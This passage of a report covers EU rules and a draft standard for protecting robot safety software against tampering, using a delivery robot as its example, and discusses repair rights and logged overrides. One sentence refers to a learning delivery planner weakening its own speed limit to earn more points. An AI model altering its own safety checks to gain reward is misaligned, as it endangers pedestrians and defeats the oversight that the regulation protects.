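The rule covers data as well as code, so it would apply to the rover's stored braking rate and wheel diameter. A manufacturer would also find it hard to justify keeping a speed limit in a settings file that the main controller can overwrite.

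The regulation requires "adequate" rather than tamper-proof protection, and it does not specify which attackers the protection must stop or what skill and budget to assume. If the state of the art does not allow a design to meet every objective, the design must come as close as possible. This is realistic, because specialists with enough equipment have broken even hardened chips. But it leaves manufacturers to decide what is adequate, and two of them could reach very different answers for the same robot.

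Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", a phrase that does not obviously include the owner. Other provisions probably do cover owners. Section 1.1.9 covers intentional corruption without specifying who commits it, and designers must allow for misuse that follows from "readily predictable human behaviour". Shops openly sell devices that make electric bicycles faster, so a manufacturer can hardly call such tampering unpredictable. Courts have not yet had a chance to decide whether these provisions apply to owners.

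Section 1.2.1 also requires designers to prevent operators, and the machine itself, from changing settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, including while the machine is learning. "Operator" includes people who install, adjust, maintain or repair the machine. The manufacturer of the delivery planner is therefore legally required to prevent it from weakening its own speed limit to earn more points.

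Machines with "self-evolving behaviour", such as those that continue to learn, must meet further requirements. They must stay within their defined task and movement space, record data about the decisions of their safety software, and keep that data for a year. It must also be possible to correct them at all times so that they remain safe, which is hard to achieve if a safety check is stored in permanent memory.

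The log of interventions and safety software versions must cover five years after each upload. Under the regulation, it serves only to demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The rule does not give a pedestrian injured by the robot, or an independent mechanic, the right to read the log.

### Safety functions under remote orders

Under section 3.3, an autonomous mobile machine must perform its safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor orders an action. If the supervisor tells the delivery robot to start while a child is standing in front of it, the robot must still detect the child and stay where it is. This resembles James P. Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor always be invoked.

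Section 3.2.4 of the regulation also limits the supervisor's orders to stopping the machine, starting it, and moving it to a safe position and state. These orders are available only if the supervisor can see the machine's surroundings, directly or through cameras, and the machine's protective devices are working. An intruder who takes over a compliant console therefore cannot use it to raise the speed limit. But the machine must not operate when the supervisory function is inactive, so an intruder who blocks the connection may be able to stop a fleet, as with Sterritt's expiring permissions.

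Remotely driven machines must respond only to the intended control units, and must stop if the driver loses control or an expected signal does not arrive in time. A commercial robot with the Vision 60's flaw, which let anyone on its internal Wi-Fi network steer it, would break the first requirement.

### The draft standard EN 50742

The European standard EN 50742 is meant to turn "adequate protection" into something a designer can check. According to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, it was still a final draft on 5 October 2026, and national standards bodies were voting on it. Even after publication, manufacturers who follow it can presume that they comply with the regulation only once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal. The European Commission also planned a guide to the regulation by January 2027, and KANBrief (2025) reports that one of the five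 groups writing it deals with corruption.

CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026) is a draft that the European electrotechnical standards body circulated for comment, so the final text may differ. Under it, designers begin with an ordinary risk assessment, which identifies the hazards and the safety functions that reduce them. They then identify the assets each function depends on, such as software, settings and sensor signals, and every connection through which someone could corrupt them. The draft's definition of a connection includes even a single wire or the wires of the power supply. Designers must eliminate the vulnerabilities they find, reduce those they cannot eliminate, and tell the user how to deal with the rest.

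An attack potential expresses how likely an attack is to succeed, given the attacker's capability, the window of opportunity and the machine's exposure. Designers may not lower it by arguing that nobody would want to attack their machine, because, according to the draft, no one can predict whether anyone will. In the earlier formula's added term, *as*, the draft in effect leaves out *a*, the number of attempts, and rates *s*, the chance that an attempt succeeds. This is sensible, but the result is a grade rather than an accident rate, so engineers cannot add it to the failure probabilities behind safety integrity levels.

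The attack potential and the severity of the possible harm determine a safety-related security level (SRSL) for each safety function. SRSL0 is for completely isolated functions and adds no requirements. The others add the following:

| | SRSL1 | SRSL2 | SRSL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack potential | Low | Moderate | Significant or critical |
| People and devices making changes | Authentication and authorisation | Authentication and authorisation | Unique identities with specific privileges |
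| Installed software and settings | Integrity check at start-up | Integrity check at start-up and periodically | Cryptographic check at start-up and periodically |
| Start-up process | Integrity check | Integrity check | Secure boot |
| New safety software | No authenticity check | Signature or equivalent | Signature or equivalent |
| Messages | Integrity check | Integrity check | Cryptographic rejection of altered or replayed messages |
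| Physical tampering | Detection, for example by a seal | Detection, for example by a seal | Detection, for example by a seal |

If the possible injury is reversible, SRSL1 may be enough for a moderate attack potential and SRSL2 for a significant one.

The draft allows a simple checksum for the integrity checks at SRSL1 and SRSL2, which won't stop an intruder who can also replace the stored checksum. The last row is even weaker, because it requires that opening an SRSL3 machine's case leave a trace but doesn't require anything to slow down the person opening it.

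Under the draft's approach B, manufacturers can instead follow selected parts of IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems. The draft treats the two routes as equals, though their requirements differ. Approach B mostly uses the second of the series' four security levels, which assumes attackers with simple means and few resources, and that level does not rise with the machine's exposure. But it also requires embedded components to have physical tamper resistance as well as detection. A manufacturer could therefore choose whichever route is easier for an existing design.

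### The delivery robot under the draft

Suppose the designer of the delivery robot applies approach A to the limit of 1.5 m/s on pavements.

1. **Hazard.** The robot could hit a pedestrian. The injury could be permanent, so the concession for reversible harm does not apply.
2. **Assets.** The limit depends on the check's firmware, the stored limit, the wheel diameter, the wheel-speed signal and the link to the motor drives.
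3. **Connections.** The robot has a mobile network connection, Bluetooth for setting it up, a maintenance port and a debug port. It works unattended in public and spends its nights in the owner's garage.
4. **Elimination.** The designer disables the debug port and replaces the Bluetooth set-up with a cable.
5. **Level.** Anyone on the internet can try to attack the mobile connection at any hour, so the designer rates the attack potential as significant. That leads to SRSL3, for which the draft itself gives an internet connection as an example.

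At this level, each technician gets a personal login, which might permit changes to the wheel diameter but not to the speed limit. The safety chip uses secure boot and accepts only signed firmware and settings. Every command from the check to the motor drives carries an authentication code and a counter, so the drives can reject forged and repeated commands. If verifying the code delays braking by 50 milliseconds, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels another 7.5 centimetres. The draft requires designers to make sure that security measures don't cause this kind of danger.

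The MiR100's default password and the shared key in Unitree's updates would fail at SRSL3. But a robot could meet every requirement in the table and still start the flawed version 7 of its speed check, because that version has a valid signature and the table does not require a rollback counter. The draft also sets no interval for the periodic checks, so checking once a day would appear to satisfy the wording. An owner who replaces the $150 motor controller at home only has to break a seal.

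The log must record changes to safety settings and software but need not record failed attempts to change them, so an operator may get no warning before an intruder succeeds. The draft requires the log to contain at least the last intervention of each type, and separately requires records of each intervention to be kept for five years. If a manufacturer met only the first requirement, an owner could remove the speed limit on Monday and restore it on Friday, and the log would keep only Friday's entry.

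German test bodies have already turned the draft into an inspection. DGUV's *Grundsätze für die Prüfung und Zertifizierung des Schutzes vor Korrumpierung* (2026), from the umbrella organisation of the country's statutory accident insurers, is a checklist of 66 points. The manufacturer supplies a working machine, its threat assessment, and lists of its interfaces and software components. For most points, the tester checks whether a document exists or is plausible. Three points explicitly require a hands-on test: reading the log, making a change to see whether the machine records it unaided, and trying to manipulate the log. Testers record the detailed SRSL requirements separately, and that part may involve more attacks. The RP2350 challenge suggests that more attacks would help, because its winners found flaws that a review of the chip's documents would probably have missed.

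The regulation lets most manufacturers assess their own machines, but requires an independent body to assess those with a safety function that uses self-evolving machine learning. A machine with a conventional speed limit and a poorly protected settings file could therefore reach the market without an outside inspection.

### Factory robots, road vehicles and connected products

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, added cybersecurity requirements, but only where security affects the robot's safety. One part of the standard is for robot manufacturers and the other is for the integrators who build robots into production lines. The standard is mainly about preventing danger, including danger from unauthorised access, and imposes no general duty to log tampering. It does not cover service robots that the public can approach, such as the delivery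 robot.

UN Regulations 155 and 156 apply to road vehicles, and the EU has required both for all new vehicles since July 2024. Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to run a system for managing cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life and to report to the approval authority at least once a year. The vehicle must be able to detect and prevent attacks and provide data for investigating them. The regulation's list of threats includes falsifying mileage and altering brake settings, which an owner might well do. Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to protect the authenticity of software updates, and a failed update must leave the vehicle with its previous software or in a safe state.

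The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and can connect to a network or another device, including many robots that also fall under the Machinery Regulation. According to *Security-Anforderungen der Maschinenverordnung* (Traxler, 2026), manufacturers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026, and the rest of the act applies from 11 December 2027. Under a requirement that CEN-CENELEC (2026) labels "Tampering", products must protect their programs, commands and settings against changes "not authorised by the user". This leaves a large exception for an owner who wants a faster robot, because he has authorised the change himself. The act also requires products to record security-related activity but lets users opt out.

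A robot that falls under both laws must satisfy both, so its manufacturer cannot use the act's opt-out to avoid the Machinery Regulation's log. Standards for the act are still being developed. IBF Solutions reports that two of them, on vocabulary and general principles, passed their formal vote in early October 2026. *Deep Dive Session Security Controls* (D'Amato, 2026) presented a draft of the standard on detailed security measures. *Brussels issues guidance to support businesses' implementation of EU Cyber Resilience Act* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the EU published guidance for businesses in July.

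| Rules | Resistance to tampering | Evidence of tampering | Tampering by the owner | How manufacturers show compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | "Adequate" protection of safety software and data | Log of interventions for five years | Probably covered | Usually their own assessment; an independent body for learned safety functions |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Security measures where safety is at stake | No general logging duty | Partly, through limits on access | Their own assessment or voluntary certification |
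| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | Protection of the vehicle and its updates | Data for investigations and yearly reports | Partly, through the list of threats | Audit and vehicle approval by an authority |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Protection against changes the user has not authorised | Security records, with an opt-out | Mostly not covered | Usually their own assessment; stricter for listed products |

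None of these rules specifies how difficult a successful attack must be, whereas the points system for smartcards roughly does. The rules do more to make manufacturers consider tampering than to establish how much of it a given machine can withstand.

### The dispute over locks

A lock that accepts only the manufacturer's software keeps out thieves and careless owners. Manufacturers argue that this protects people who never agreed to any risk, such as a pedestrian who might be hit by a robot modified to deliver faster. They also worry that an injured person may sue them for an accident that somebody else's software caused.

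Independent repairers reply that the same lock gives the manufacturer a monopoly. If a robot rejects a new wheel sensor until an authorised technician registers it, the owner has to pay whatever the technician charges, and may have to scrap the robot if the manufacturer goes bankrupt. Security researchers add that they can't verify safety checks without being allowed to examine them.

Locks can also serve purposes that have nothing to do with safety. In December 2023, the Polish security group Dragon Sector reported that trains built by Newag contained code that stopped them from running after they had spent time in competitors' workshops. Newag denied responsibility and sued the researchers. The railway operators could not have found the code by relying on the control software's official description.

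In the United States, section 1201 of the copyright law prohibits people from bypassing a technical lock on copyrighted software, even in a machine they own. The Library of Congress grants exemptions every three years. The current ones took effect in October 2024 and last until October 2027:

- For cars, boats and farm vehicles, they permit diagnosis, repair and lawful modification.
- For consumer and medical devices, they permit diagnosis, maintenance and repair.
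- For commercial kitchen equipment in shops and restaurants, they permit repair. Campaigners had asked for an exemption for commercial and industrial equipment in general, but did not get it.
- For any lawfully acquired device, they permit good-faith security research under certain conditions.

A researcher may therefore break the lock on a factory robot to study its safety check, but no matching exemption lets the factory break it to repair the robot. The delivery robot might count as a motorised land vehicle, though the rule's examples are cars, commercial vehicles and tractors. The exemptions also don't permit anyone to sell unlocking tools, so an owner with the right to make a repair may have no practical way to do it. The exemptions apply only to copyright law, so an owner who removes a speed limit that another law requires still breaks that law.

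An EU directive on the repair of goods, which has applied since 31 July 2026, bars manufacturers of listed consumer products from using hardware or software to obstruct repair unless they have legitimate and objective reasons. The list includes washing machines, phones, and products with batteries for light transport, such as electric bicycles, but not commercial robots. A manufacturer probably has a legitimate reason to lock a bicycle's motor so that it can't assist above 25 km/h, but a lock that rejects a replacement battery of the right type would be harder to justify.

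European car repairers have stronger rights, which they have already tested in court against a security argument. Fiat Chrysler had put a gateway in front of the diagnostic port and required independent workshops to register and connect through its server before they could change anything, which it defended as protection against hackers. In October 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a manufacturer may not impose conditions on this access beyond those in the vehicle approval law. UN Regulation 155 did not help the company, because it does not affect laws on access to vehicles. The ruling does not make gateways unlawful, but legislators, not individual manufacturers, decide the conditions for access through them.

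The Machinery Regulation itself requires some openness. Users must be able to test safety functions where applicable, and the manufacturer must supply any special equipment they need to do so. Automated machines must have a connection for diagnostic equipment. A business that makes a "substantial modification" takes over the manufacturer's legal duties, which deters careless changes without the need for a technical lock. However, the definition covers only changes that call for new guards, protective devices or measures for stability and strength. Someone who deletes a speed limit could argue that the change falls outside this definition because the remedy is to restore the limit, not to add anything.

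### Locking only the safety part

One proposed compromise is to lock the safety check and leave the rest of the machine open. The law seems to allow this, since section 1.1.9 protects only the software and data that matter for compliance. On the delivery robot, the manufacturer could seal the speed check with the motor drive and let anyone replace the battery, lid, cameras or navigation software. If 10,000 robots each need four repairs a year and one repair in 20 involves the sealed unit, authorised workshops would have to handle 2,000 repairs a year instead of 40,000.

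This compromise on repair rights works only if engineers separated the safety check from the controller when they designed the device, years earlier. If a robot's collision detection runs on its main computer, the whole computer is safety-critical, and the manufacturer can truthfully say that opening any of it to owners puts people at risk.

The boundary is also hard to draw. A new wheel may have a different diameter, which the speed check must account for. The manufacturer can give independent workshops keys that sign calibration values within narrow ranges, as described earlier, and sell the sealed unit as a spare part so that a broken one can be replaced without scrapping the robot. To stop manufacturers from calling everything a safety part, a regulator could make them name the safety function that each lock protects. Much of this information already exists, because the draft standard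 requires designers to document their safety functions and interfaces.

In January 2023, the tractor maker John Deere and the American Farm Bureau Federation agreed to a version of this compromise, under which farmers and independent workshops could get diagnostic tools and manuals but not use them to override safety features. Two years later, the US Federal Trade Commission sued the company, alleging that it still kept the fully functional repair software for its dealers, so the agreement had evidently not settled what access owners should get to everything besides safety features.

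### An override that leaves a record

A safety check can sometimes cause harm. For example, a robot designed not to move while its sensors detect a person may stay on that person's leg. Some people therefore propose an emergency override that anyone, or any trained person, can use, with each use logged to discourage abuse.

For some machines, a mechanical override is enough. ISO 10218 has long required that people be able to move an industrial robot's joints without motor power in an emergency, usually by releasing the brakes. If a delivery robot had a similar brake release, two passers-by could push it off a railway crossing. The release cannot make the robot drive faster, and an intruder cannot use it over a network. People would need to use it carefully on a slope, where a heavy robot could roll away.

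Where the machine must move under its own power, the override should replace the normal limit with a stricter one. For example, the robot might move at 0.3 m/s for as long as someone holds down a button. VDMA, the German machine builders' association, has taken a related approach with a special operating mode for maintenance, meant to remove the reason for defeating safeguards.

The log adds less protection than its supporters hope. If workers use the override once a month on each of 10,000 robots, they create about 330 entries a day. If the operator investigates 2% of those entries, someone who misuses the override once has a 2% chance of being investigated. Someone who misuses it every day for a month has a 45% chance, and by then has worked without the check for weeks. If the owner misuses it, he may also be the only person who reads the log. A logged override is therefore acceptable when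 it is nearly harmless, but logging is a poor substitute for limiting what the override can do.

### Access for independent testing

Independent testing conflicts least with safety, because a tester needs to observe and challenge the check but doesn't need to change it on machines in use. A manufacturer could publish the check's source code, let anyone read the hash of the installed version, and provide a way to command an unsafe speed on a test stand. These steps would reduce the value of secrecy, but secrecy only makes the first attack harder to find.

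Deeper tests need a robot with an open debug port. The manufacturer could sell researchers special units, each with its own keys and with motor drives that work only on a test stand, so that a thief could not use one to unlock other robots or drive it in public. But a special unit may not behave like the ordinary product. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests because their software detected the test, and in 2014 independent researchers measured the cars on the road and found higher emissions. Testers therefore also need to buy ordinary robots without telling the manufacturer, and to have the legal right to bypass their locks.

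Publishing a flaw can put people at risk if the manufacturer has no fix, and the Robotic Hacking Community found evidence of a fix for only about half of the robot flaws in its database. The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to have a policy for handling reports of flaws, and DGUV's checklist already includes an emergency contact on the company's website. A deadline for publication would give the manufacturer time to respond without letting it suppress the finding. If the deadline passed without a fix, owners would at least learn that they should disconnect the robot from the network or stop using it in public.
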